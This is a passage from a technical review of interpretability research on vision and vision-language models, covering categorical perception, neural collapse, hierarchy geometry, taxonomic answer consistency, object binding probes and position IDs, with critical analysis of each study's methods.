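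Part of this growth follows from the task. A classifier's output has to be categorical, and the researchers used that output to align the digit series, so a layer just before it is likely to peak where they were aligned. The change also begins well before the output and builds gradually, which is more informative. However, all the networks were trained on labels for the classes in the test, and none was a vision transformer.

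### Boundaries that come from the input

A peak at a boundary does not prove that a network has learned a category, because the input itself may change abruptly there. The tongue in the cat and dog pictures is a small example of such a change. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) studies a much cleaner example, the extra digit gained from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100.

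Cacioli compared two predictions for the distance between the activations of numbers i and j in a language model:

continuous: d = |log i − log j|

with a boundary: d = |log i − log j| + 1 if i and j have different numbers of digits

Cacioli put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences, measured the distances between their activations in six models, and checked how well two predictions ranked those distances. The continuous prediction uses the difference between the numbers' natural logarithms, and the other adds 1 to that difference when a pair crosses the boundary between 9 and 10. This puts 9 and 10 0.11 apart in the continuous version and 1.11 apart in the boundary version, while 10 and 11 are 0.10 apart in both. In the main analysis, the boundary version did better at every layer in all six models, with an average gain in rank correlation between 0.02 and 0.09.

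Around 100, the gain was between 0.16 and 0.48 in the five instruction-tuned models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary at 100 is stronger than the one at 10. The continuous prediction already reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 around 10, but only 0.14 to 0.44 around 100, so an added boundary had more room to improve the fit there.

The controls support the view that the effect depends on how numbers are written. Cacioli found no boundary effect for temperature, where "hot" and "cold" are familiar categories but 21 and 23 degrees look alike as text. Llama, Mistral and Phi models had the digit boundary in their activations even though they could not report the distinction when asked. The effect does not require a change in the number of tokens, since Llama encodes 9 and 10 as one token each. Cacioli slightly overstates the result in describing the effect as absent at control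 positions such as 150. In at least four models, the boundary version gained 0.01 to 0.04 there, though this was several times less than at 100.

Input format can therefore produce the signature of categorical perception in a model that cannot state the category. It is harder to establish that "format alone" produces it, because these models had all been trained on text in which a number's digit count is a useful clue to its size. Testing untrained copies would help to separate the effect of the format from the effect of what the models learned about it.

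Addressing the same concern in vision requires measuring the distances between the input images and repeating the test on an untrained network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did both. The late peaks between cats and dogs did not follow the differences between the images, so input format is unlikely to explain them.

### Neural collapse

Training on labels can push clustering to an extreme called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when training continues after the classifier labels every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so that all the training images of cats produce nearly the same activation. The class means also spread out evenly, approaching equal lengths and equal angles to one another when measured from the average of all classes.

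The angle follows from simple algebra. If there are C classes of equal size, their means m₁ to m_C, measured from the overall average, add up to zero. If each has length r and every pair has the same cosine, then

0 = |m₁ + … + m_C|² = C r² + C(C − 1) r² cos θ

so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). Two class means point in opposite directions, and three form an equilateral triangle. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the cosine is about −0.001, so any two means are almost at right angles.

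Labels produce this arrangement because the usual loss, −log p for the correct class, keeps falling as the correct class's score pulls further ahead of the others. Training normally limits the size of the weights, so the network can't keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its scores. If the network is flexible enough to place each training image anywhere, keeping individual cats apart does nothing to reduce the loss, which is lowest when all images of a class sit at one point and the points for different classes are as far apart as possible.

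This argument applies whatever the classes are. If a researcher assigned photographs to ten classes at random, a network large enough to memorise the labels would have the same best arrangement. The clusters would disappear on new photographs, because the labels follow no pattern. Collapse on training images is therefore no evidence that the classes are natural kinds, groupings that exist in the world whether or not anyone labels them.

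Clustering on new images is better evidence than clustering on training images, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated their index on images kept out of training. Such clustering shows that the network can recognise the classes from pixels. But a network can also learn to recognise brands of car or the work of one photographer, so the clustering doesn't show that the network would have grouped the images the same way without labels. A network trained without labels, such as DINOv2, would give a fairer test.

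Complete collapse would also erase any hierarchy. If all class means are equally far apart, a terrier is as far from a spaniel as from a lorry. Such a collapse would make two dogs in one picture hard to tell apart as well.

### Parents, children and right angles

Real networks usually keep some relations between classes. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured these relations in 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database in which "terrier" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". They represented each concept by the centroid, or average, of its members. They also rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance.

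Shang and colleagues report three average cosines for a child concept such as "dog", its parent "mammal" and a sibling such as "cat". The cosine is about 0.72 between child and parent, about 0 between the parent and the difference vector (child minus parent), and about −0.30 between the difference vectors of two siblings. The pattern holds at every layer. They conclude that the features distinguishing a dog from other mammals are orthogonal to "mammal" and do not alter it, an arrangement called hierarchical orthogonality.

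The meaning of these numbers depends on how the parent vectors are made. Suppose the parent p is the average of its k children c₁ to c_k. The differences cᵢ − p then add up to zero, so

(1/k) Σ (cᵢ − p)·p = 0

whatever the vectors represent. If the differences have equal lengths, their cosines with the parent also average exactly zero. The differences between the parent and its children are like the class means in neural collapse, since both sets add up to zero. For equal lengths, their average cosine with one another is therefore −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. The reported −0.30 lies between the two.

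*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) reports the same right angles in CLIP. The paper averages CLIP's image vectors to get a vector for each ImageNet class, then averages the children's vectors to get each higher category. The near-zero average cosine follows from this construction. Random pairings of vectors gave a higher cosine, but they break the link between a parent and the children that were averaged to make it.

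The construction is less clear in Shang and colleagues' description, which does not specify whether the members of "mammal" include the images of dogs and cats. If they do, the algebra applies at least approximately. Even if "mammal" has its own images, their centroid will be close to the average of the child categories' centroids as long as those images show a similar mix of animals.

Shang and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the parent with an unrelated concept. The last column of the table adds a control they did not report. It is calculated for four unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, with their average as a mock parent.

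| Cosine | True parent | Unrelated concept | Average of four unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with reference | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Child minus reference, with reference | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Child minus reference, with sibling minus reference | −0.30 | 0.73 | −0.33 |

The unrelated concept gives very different results, but it isn't an average of the children, so comparing against it can't show whether averaging explains the pattern. The mock parent reproduces both the right angle and the negative cosine between siblings, even though its four "children" have nothing in common.

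The cosine of 0.72 between child and parent is better evidence, because unrelated children would give only about 0.50. Siblings must therefore share something that unrelated concepts lack. The control with an unrelated concept also supports this conclusion. If all the vectors have the same length, its value of 0.73 implies a cosine of about 0.46 between siblings, compared with 0 between unrelated concepts.

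Nguyen and colleagues found another result that averaging doesn't guarantee. They drew a cone around each category, wide enough to contain its descendants, and counted how many other categories fell inside. Most branches of the hierarchy were compact and well separated from the rest.

The evidence therefore supports clustering at several levels, with breeds grouped into dogs and dogs into mammals. It does not yet show that networks use perpendicular directions for finer distinctions. The algebra fixes only an average, so the angle to the parent could still vary widely between individual children. In the four models for which Shang and colleagues show the full distribution, the cosines are centred on zero, with less spread in the vision models. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, random groups can also give values near zero. A stronger test would build each parent from separate data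 and compare it with averages of random groups of the same size.

### Models built for hierarchy

Some researchers have tried to build a hierarchy into the geometry of the model. MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP are relatives of CLIP that place their vectors in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree grows in the same way, so a tree fits into this space with little distortion. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) says the designers expected general concepts to settle near the centre and specific ones further out. Each general concept would have a cone opening outwards from it that contained the more specific concepts it covers. "Golden retriever" would then lie further out than "dog", inside the cone for "dog".

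Kim and colleagues audited seven released models. How strongly a vector experiences the curvature of the space depends on u = √c·ρ, where c is the curvature and ρ the vector's length. The stretching of distances compared with flat space is

H(u) = u / asinh(u)

H is 1.10 at u = 0.84 and 1.135 at u = 1. The largest observed u for any image was 0.37, where H is only 1.02, so the models were working in nearly flat space.

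The designers had set a lower limit of 0.1 on the curvature. To test whether this limit was the cause, Kim and colleagues trained new models with a limit of 0.001. In HyCoCLIP the curvature fell to about 0.009, but the vectors became three times as long and u stayed near 0.2.

The training loss helps to explain the low curvature. It penalises a child that lies outside its parent's cone, and the cone gets wider as u gets smaller. For u above 0.2, the cone's half-angle is arcsin(0.2/u), which is 42° at u = 0.3 and reaches the maximum of 90° at u = 0.2. Lowering the curvature therefore reduces the penalty without putting any concept in the right order. The cones around text vectors were already at the maximum in all three families, so the low rate of violations is weak evidence of hierarchy. Curvature still fell when the researchers removed the penalty, though more slowly, so this shortcut is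 only part of the cause.

Even a nearly flat space could hold an order from general to specific, so Kim and colleagues tested for one directly. They took 100 pairs of a specific class and its general category, checked whether the specific one had the longer vector, and repeated the check with the pairs shuffled. Shuffling keeps any overall tendency for specific names to have longer vectors, so if there is a real hierarchy, the true pairs should score higher than the shuffled ones. None of the released models scored detectably higher on the true pairs. A test that moved step by step towards more general concepts showed weak order when the candidates came only from the correct branch, but no usable order across the full hierarchy.

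The audit could have missed small effects. The shuffling test would reliably detect an advantage of about 13.5 percentage points, and the largest difference in the released models was about 5. The audit also found some positive signs. In MERU, vectors for general and specific concepts differed slightly in length within branches. In the hyperbolic models, captions for whole images tended to have longer vectors than captions for regions of the same images, as the designers intended.

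The models encode taxonomic information mostly in the angles between vectors. Among 100 everyday classes, the correlation between cosine distance and distance in WordNet was 0.46 to 0.49 for the released hyperbolic models highlighted in the audit, and 0.37 for ordinary CLIP. Adding the vectors' lengths explained at most 0.3% more of the variation. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were also much better than CLIP at finding images for broad categories. MERU, which is also hyperbolic, was not, so the advantage may come from the image regions and captions that the other two were trained on.

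### From embeddings to answers

Even if a VLM's activations contain a taxonomy, its answers may not follow it. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested whether VLMs' answers do so, using about a million multiple-choice questions built from six taxonomies. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the model must choose the correct order, family, genus and species in separate questions. Each question has four options from the same level, and the three wrong ones are the labels that another model rated most similar to the image. The main score, hierarchical consistency, counts a photograph only if the model answers correctly at every level.

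Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, chose the right species for 65.5% of the birds but got the whole four-level path right for only 43.8%. Its accuracy averaged 80.9% across the levels. If its errors at different levels were independent, it would get about 42% of whole paths right, so it answered almost as if the questions were unrelated. The 72-billion-parameter version got 55.0% of plant species and 32.8% of plant paths right, and GPT-4o got 63.0% and 35.5%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current frontier models.

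To find where the taxonomy is lost, Tan and colleagues trained linear probes for every taxonomic level on the average of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens at three stages: after the image encoder, after the projector that feeds the language model, and at the language model's last layer. On birds and plants, the probes had higher species accuracy and consistency than the model's answers, and their results were about the same at all three stages. For plants, the species probe reached about 65% accuracy among 4,271 species, while the model scored 41.6% with only four options.

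These probes have advantages over the model. They were trained on thousands of labelled photographs from the same collections, and Tan and colleagues report each probe's best test score during training, which slightly overstates its performance. A probe can also memorise which order each bird species belongs to, so a fairer test would use species absent from its training.

Tan and colleagues then replaced each photograph with the name of the species or object and asked the language model the same questions about its higher categories. This removes vision from the task. The comparable figure for photographs is the chance that the rest of the path is right when the most specific answer is right. It is calculated by dividing the share of photographs for which every answer on the path is right by the share for which the species or object is right. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

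| Taxonomy | Most specific answer right | Whole path right | Path right if most specific answer is right | Path right from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.5 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet animals | 80.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| iNaturalist animals | 41.3 | 19.4 | 47.0 | 52.1 |
| iNaturalist plants | 41.6 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet artefacts | 85.2 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 35.1 |

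For the three animal taxonomies, the last two columns nearly match. Once the model has named the animal, it places that animal in the hierarchy about as well as it does from text, which supports the claim that the language model is the bottleneck. For plants and artefacts, the model does much worse from photographs than from names, so something else must also go wrong. Guessing explains part of this gap for plants, because one guess in four gives the right species but doesn't help the model identify its family. Tan and colleagues suggest that photographs of artefacts often contain several objects, and that a question about a general category may lead the model to the wrong object.

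GPT-4o doesn't fit the explanation. It got 96.7% of plant paths right from names alone, so its errors on photographs must have another cause. Models without a large language model have the problem too. SigLIP identified 86.9% of ImageNet animals but got only 24.4% of the paths right.

Extra training had a similarly mixed effect. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plants, its consistency rose from 64.2% to 84.9% on names and from 17.7% to 29.3% on photographs. They read the larger gain on text as further evidence that the language model is the bottleneck. But when the trained model got the species right from a photograph, it got the whole path right only 62% of the time, well below its score on names, so better taxonomic knowledge in the language model was not enough to close the gap.

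Tan and colleagues also probed the language model's activations for plant names. Probes on the deeper layers recovered the full path almost perfectly, even when the input was only the name. As with the photographs, the probes might have memorised which family each name belongs to. Tan and colleagues found hierarchical orthogonality in the same language model, both before and after its training on images, although the model answered many questions about the hierarchy wrongly. If the orthogonality comes largely from averaging, there is little reason to expect it to predict correct answers.

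## Binding parts and features into objects

A network can detect every category in an image and still misrepresent the scene. Suppose one image shows a red square beside a blue circle, and another shows a blue square beside a red circle. Both contain the features red, blue, square and circle. To tell the images apart, a network must also represent which colour goes with which shape, a requirement known as the binding problem.

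*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem with two codes. The feature code F has a 1 for every feature that appears anywhere in the image, and the object code O has a 1 for every combination of features that appears.

| Image | F: red, blue, square, circle | O: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
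| Blue square, red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The information that an activation Z contains about the objects, beyond what it contains about the features, is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

If the two images are equally common, this is one bit for a network that distinguishes them and zero for a network that only lists features.

In a vision transformer, an object usually covers many patches, so binding also involves determining which patches belong together. Most of the research on binding in image encoders has studied this grouping.

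### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict whether two patches lie on the same object. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had outlined the objects. If x and y are the activations of the two patches at one layer, the main probes were

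additive: σ(w·x + w·y + b)

diagonal quadratic: σ(Σₖ wₖxₖyₖ + b)

full quadratic: σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here w is a list of weights, W is a symmetric matrix of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns a score into a probability. Other probes classified each patch separately, by the category or identity of its object, and then compared the results.

From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onward, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate, and both quadratic probes clearly beat the additive one. Li and colleagues suggest that the network represents the relation in a quadratic form, which would fit the way attention multiplies vectors together.

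However, the additive probe had to fail whatever the network represents. Let s be a probe's score before σ, so that a positive score means "same object". If p₁ and p₂ are patches on one object and q₁ and q₂ are patches on another, then

s(p₁, p₂) + s(q₁, q₂) = s(p₁, q₁) + s(p₂, q₂)

because both sides equal w·(p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂) + 2b. If the scores for both same-object pairs are positive, at least one of the mixed pairs must also get a positive score. When all patches of an object have the same activation, the score for a mixed pair is exactly the average of the scores for the two same-object pairs. An additive probe can't accept both of those and reject the mixed pair.

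For example, every patch of one object might have the activation (1, 0) and every patch of the other (0, 1). A linear probe on a single patch could then identify its object perfectly, but an additive probe on pairs still couldn't tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Multiplying the two activations entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 for patches of the same object and 0 for a mixed pair. The probe needs the multiplication because the task is a comparison, so its failure without it is little evidence about the model.

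The accuracy of the full quadratic probe is more informative. The table gives this accuracy at each model's best layer, with depth measured from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
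| MAE ViT-Large | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% | 0% | – |

Li and colleagues also tried a rule that labels two patches "same" when the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, the rule's only learned number. It reached 77.2%, slightly more than the MAE probe, so the MAE result is no evidence of object binding. The MAE result also shows that the vision transformer architecture doesn't guarantee a strong signal. Li and colleagues suggest that DINO's training encourages binding because the network has to produce consistent outputs for different views of the same objects. They didn't test this explanation, and the models differ in their training data as well as their objectives.

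### Identical cars and shuffled vectors

A probe could get many pairs right from category alone, since a patch of car and a patch of tree can't belong to the same object. The quadratic probe did better than a comparison of predicted categories, which suggests it also used more specific information. To examine this, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches that looked similar. In the middle layers, it increasingly separated the individual objects, but in the late layers it grouped all the red cars together.

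Identical patches are especially difficult because attention gives them identical outputs unless their position codes differ. Position became harder to decode late in the network, and error rose markedly at layer 21. Li and colleagues propose that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it in favour of category.

They also placed four copies of a car in one image and subtracted the activations of matching patches. The differences formed a separate cluster for each pair of cars and lay along only a few directions, which they interpret as a compact code for object identity. But the copies were in different places, so a code for location alone could produce similar clusters.

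To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to extract a "binding vector" from each patch at layer 18. They then shuffled these vectors between the patches of an image, trained new classifiers on the altered activations, and measured how well the classifiers' outlines overlapped with the true ones.

| Measure | Original | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
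| Outlining individual objects (higher is better) | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Outlining categories (higher is better) | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| DINO training loss (lower is better) | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

The score for outlining individual objects fell by about 20%, compared with 11% for categories. This would be expected if the binding vectors help separate objects, but the comparison has no control that shuffles an equally large random part of the activation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on other tasks.

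The opposite intervention used the human-drawn outlines to give all patches of an object the same average binding vector. This raised the score for individual objects from 35.1 to 37.0. Because the outlines supplied part of the answer, the gain shows only that the new classifiers could use the information.

Some evidence also suggests that binding is related to attention. In two middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20. These correlations correspond to at most 4% of the variation in attention weights, and they don't show that binding directs attention.

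### Binding that fades with distance

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argues that a single accuracy figure hides what the probe has learned. Pairs of patches from one object tend to be near each other, and a probe that links any two nearby patches would therefore get a high score. Singal trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured how often they linked patches of the same object at each distance. The results fit the curve

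P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the link weakens, a is the size of the part that fades, and c is a floor that remains at long distances. For DINOv3 on the COCO collection of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. CLIP had a similar curve. In MAE the signal was too close to chance for any decay to be measurable.

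Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects (two to four patches) to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Most of this drop comes from the distance between patches, since accuracy at a given distance is nearly the same for objects of different sizes. The probe also linked a part, such as a handle, to the whole object as readily as it linked two patches within that object.

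Singal concludes that the decay is a property of the representation because it appeared with three kinds of probe. This doesn't quite follow, because all three were trained on pairs that were not matched for distance. Distant patches in photographs usually lie on different objects, so unless identity is perfectly decodable, any of the probes could improve its predictions by learning to use distance as well. The floor is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe links equally distant patches from different objects. If it links those just as often, the floor is not evidence of binding.

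Singal's other main finding is that the probe confuses objects of the same category. When two patches were on different objects, the probe was 13.5 percentage points less likely to classify them correctly in DINOv2 if the objects shared a category. In DINOv3 the gap was 12.5 points, and matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed the result. Singal's baseline, which classified pairs by a threshold on the cosine similarity of their activations, had gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points.

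The trained probe therefore exceeds the cosine baseline in the gap between two error rates, not in accuracy. This shows that the probe uses category in a way that general similarity between activations doesn't explain. But a larger gap means more confusion between two dogs relative to a dog and a chair, so it counts against the idea that the probe relies on individual identity. A weak classifier can also have a small gap because it does badly on both kinds of pair.

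Singal interprets the signal as local coherence plus a weaker category component. This explains much of the same-object probe's behavior, but a probe trained on easy cues may miss a subtler signal for individual objects.

### Separating two zebras

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removed those cues. Every comparison used patches from objects of one category in the same image, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at every distance and direction. For example, among pairs of zebra patches three rows and one column apart, half came from the same zebra and half from two different zebras. Proximity alone reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.79 on COCO without this matching, but was no better than guessing (0.5) with it.

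The study examined eight vision transformers without training a binding probe. In each attention head, every patch has a query, a key and a value. The head compares one patch's query with the keys of all patches to set the attention weights, which it uses to average the values. The best comparison based on queries, keys or attention separated individuals with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.81, depending on the model, while the cosine similarity of the full activations reached only 0.55 to 0.63. The values in the same heads were better at separating categories. Queries and keys are computed from the full activation, so the full activation must also contain the information that separates individuals, but cosine similarity weights every direction equally and can easily miss it.

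Patches of the same object also tended to attend to the same region of the image. If Aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j, and pⱼ is the position of patch j, the average destination is

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ

*Objects as Addresses* calls this the attention address. In one DINOv2 attention head, a person's head and torso had similar addresses although they look different, and comparing addresses separated one person from another with an AUC of 0.935. Identical copies of a zebra had different addresses. Moving one copy shifted its address with it and barely changed the other's.

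The mechanism is partly spatial. A quadratic function of row and column explains 91% of the variation in the head's average key across positions. Part of a query can combine with this pattern to favour one region of the image. In DINOv2 and most of the other models, editing that part of the query redirected attention towards another individual.

These results cast some doubt on the conclusion that later layers lose track of individual objects. The head that separated the zebras was in layer 10 of 12. Singal also found that same-category confusion in DINOv2 was greatest halfway through the network and smallest at the end, although the gap could shrink because the probe gets worse at both kinds of pair. The red cars may therefore have merged only in what one probe extracts from the full activation, while particular heads still keep individual objects apart.

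The matched test doesn't remove every local cue. Two patches of one zebra usually have more zebra between them, while patches of two different zebras may be separated by a visible edge or a gap. *I Walk the Line* (2026) identified attention heads that respond when a contour continues from one patch into the next. Disabling these heads hurt a same-object probe's performance more on intact objects than on scrambled ones. Local coherence may therefore be one cue a network uses to group patches into individual objects.

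Together, the experiments suggest that vision transformers represent more than local coherence and category. The models separate individual objects, but they seem to do so largely by location, and there is little evidence that each object has a label independent of its location.

### Binding a colour to a shape

Even a network that groups patches perfectly may not encode that the square is red. Huang and colleagues measured how well DINOv2-Large binds colour to shape, using images of 18 coloured shapes drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Identifying all the objects in an image takes 39.9 bits on average. Of these, 7.0 bits specify which colours and shapes are present, and the other 32.9 are binding information in the strict sense. The table shows how much several probes decoded.

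| Vectors and probe | Information about objects | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, linear | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
| CLS token, quadratic | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits |
| CLS token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits |
| All patches, attention with a quadratic readout | 36.8 bits | 31.0 bits |

The linear probe uses a single vector, so it could have succeeded if the CLS token had a separate direction for "red square". Its near-zero score suggests that the token has no such directions, at least not for most combinations. A quadratic probe also decoded most of what the deep network did, even when it reused the same weights for every red object and for every square.

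Probes recovered 92.2% of the object information from the patches, against 48.5% from the CLS token. The patch probe learns how much weight to give each patch, and when an object was present, it almost always gave the most weight to a patch on that object. But if an object fits inside a patch or two, its colour and shape are already together in the pixels. The patches might only be preserving this pairing, so the high score shows that the binding information is available, but not that the network computed it.

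When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in rendered scenes so that objects hid one another more, the share of binding information decoded from DINOv2 fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. But Singal found that occlusion had almost no effect on patch grouping after matching for object size. These results don't conflict, because Huang and colleagues tested colours and shapes using the CLS token and an average over patches, and averaging discards the spatial separation that patch grouping depends on. Lowering the camera also changes how each object looks, so occlusion may not be the only cause of the fall.

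### Position IDs in vision-language models

LLaVA-type VLMs often attach a feature to the wrong object, especially in crowded scenes, even though they receive the patch vectors, which should bring much of the binding information to the language model. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied how seven open VLMs complete a description that leaves out one object. For an image of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the text might mention the orange triangle and stop just before the other triangle's colour.

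They found three groups of attention heads, which in Qwen2-VL work in this order:

1. In layers 12 to 16, ID retrieval heads act on the words "orange triangle". They match the words to the image and retrieve the object's location, in the form of a vector called a position ID.
2. In layers 18 and 19, ID selection heads act on the last token and produce the position ID of the object that the text has not yet mentioned.
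3. In layers 20 to 27, feature retrieval heads use that position ID to fetch the colour and shape from the visual tokens at that location.

A position ID is much the same whichever object occupies the position. One patching experiment tests this. The researchers swapped the two triangles in a second image but kept the text unchanged, so the missing object was still the purple triangle. They then copied the outputs of the ID selection heads at the last token into the run on the original image. If those outputs encoded "purple triangle", the answer would stay the same. If they encoded a location, that location would hold the orange triangle in the original image, and the model should repeat "orange". Heads in layers 18 and 19 pushed the answer towards "orange", as the location account predicts.

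Assouel and colleagues also edited position IDs. They averaged a head's output over many images to get a vector d for each position, and then changed the output o to

o′ = o + α(d_target − d_original)

With realistic images of two coloured animals, this switched the answer to the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases, for all seven models and all three groups of heads. These results are for the best of several strengths and numbers of heads, so they are somewhat optimistic. In an earlier version of the study, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) exchanged the position IDs in the keys of two objects' visual tokens in Qwen2-VL. The model then gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time when the edit was in layers 21 to 28, and far less often when it was in earlier ones. These edits change the answer as a change of location would, which is good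 evidence that the models use position IDs and don't merely contain them.

When the researchers moved a two-by-two group of objects around a larger grid, the IDs in Qwen models mainly reflected an object's place within the group, such as top left, rather than its position on the grid. The pattern was weaker in LLaVA models. IDs from the description task also worked in questions about spatial relations, and inserting the correct one made several models more accurate. Because the inserted ID gave the model the answer's location, this gain shows that the two tasks share a code, not that the model became better at spatial reasoning.

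### When objects share features

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share features. In a grid of 16 shapes, Qwen2-VL named the missing object 79% of the time when colours and shapes were varied, but only 59% when the grid used every combination of four colours and four shapes. The position IDs were also less distinct when features were shared in this way. Assouel, Campbell and Webb replaced the last token's activation at layer 18 with the average activation from the easier images with the missing object in the same place. This raised accuracy to 70%, recovering about half of the loss, so poor position IDs are one cause of the errors. The remaining errors may arise when the model retrieves the features, or the averaged activation may be an imperfect replacement.

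*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor IDs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors for two objects were more similar if they shared a colour or a shape. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with a code that combines separate colours and shapes, and at 0.63 with one that gives each combination its own unrelated vector. When the model searched for a green T, it paid more attention to green Ls and red Ts than to objects with neither feature. Such partial matches could easily interfere with locating the right object.

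People can reduce this kind of interference by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained VLMs to do something similar by writing the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. On artificial images, models trained to count up to 10 objects this way could also count 11 to 15, while the accuracy of models trained to answer directly fell to zero on those numbers. In photographs, listing the objects first also helped with larger counts, but both kinds of model struggled even with the numbers they had been trained on.

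The written coordinates reflect what happens inside the model. In Molmo, a VLM trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote coordinates. Replacing the attention for one point with the attention for another shifted the output towards the other point's coordinates, most strongly at layer 19. But the method needs example answers that list every object, so it is not yet a general remedy.

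### From positional to symbolic binding

Training on images can also change how a language model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B". The model then had to name the item that goes with "red".

A model can bind "red" to "circle" in two ways. With positional binding, it records that both are in pair 1 and uses the shared number to find item A. With symbolic binding, it copies "red" into the activation for "circle" and matches the query by content. The term "symbolic" is confusing because Buzeta and colleagues use it for this matching by content, while Assouel and colleagues call position IDs symbolic because they work as pointers independent of content.

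After training only on text with up to eight shapes, the model averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on images of the same shapes, followed by a mixture of images and text, still with at most eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Activation patching showed that binding in the last layer had changed from almost entirely positional to mainly symbolic. The researchers suggest that binding changes because an object can appear anywhere in an image, so its place in the sequence is no longer a useful shortcut.

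Images also expose the model to longer sequences, which could help by itself. To test this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the text instead of adding images. This raised accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, an increase nearly two thirds as large as the one from images, but binding remained mostly positional. Using both images and meaningless tokens raised accuracy to 83.6%. Longer sequences therefore explain a good part of the improvement in accuracy, but not the change in the type of binding.

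The evidence from large models supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Buzeta and colleagues compared the strength of symbolic and positional binding in three generations of Qwen, with and without image training. With image training, the ratio of symbolic to positional binding rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5, and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. Every text-only model was already more symbolic than positional, so the training strengthened an existing tendency. The image versions may also have had further text training, which would make it hard to attribute the whole difference to images.

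Symbolic binding in text is compatible with using position IDs for images. The ID retrieval heads first match a description to an object by its content, and later heads use the object's location to retrieve its other features. Location identifies an object reliably because two objects rarely occupy the same patches, whereas counting pairs in a list can fail once the list is longer than those in training.

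## Relations and recombinable parts

Binding records which features belong to one object, but a scene also contains relations between objects. A representation is relational if it records a relation separately from the related objects. For example, in a network with a relational code for "same", part of the activation takes one value for any matching pair, such as two red squares, two blue circles or two copies of a letter, and a different value for any mismatched pair. A representation is compositional if its parts keep their role in new combinations. For example, the part that represents "red" in a red square also represents "red" in a red violin, even if training included no red violins.

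### Same and different on unfamiliar shapes

Honeybees and three-month-old infants can learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. This is a demanding test for an image classifier, because the images labelled "same" need not share any visual feature. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts that early convolutional networks largely failed at such tasks. Later ones succeeded on images like those in training but did much worse on images that looked substantially different.

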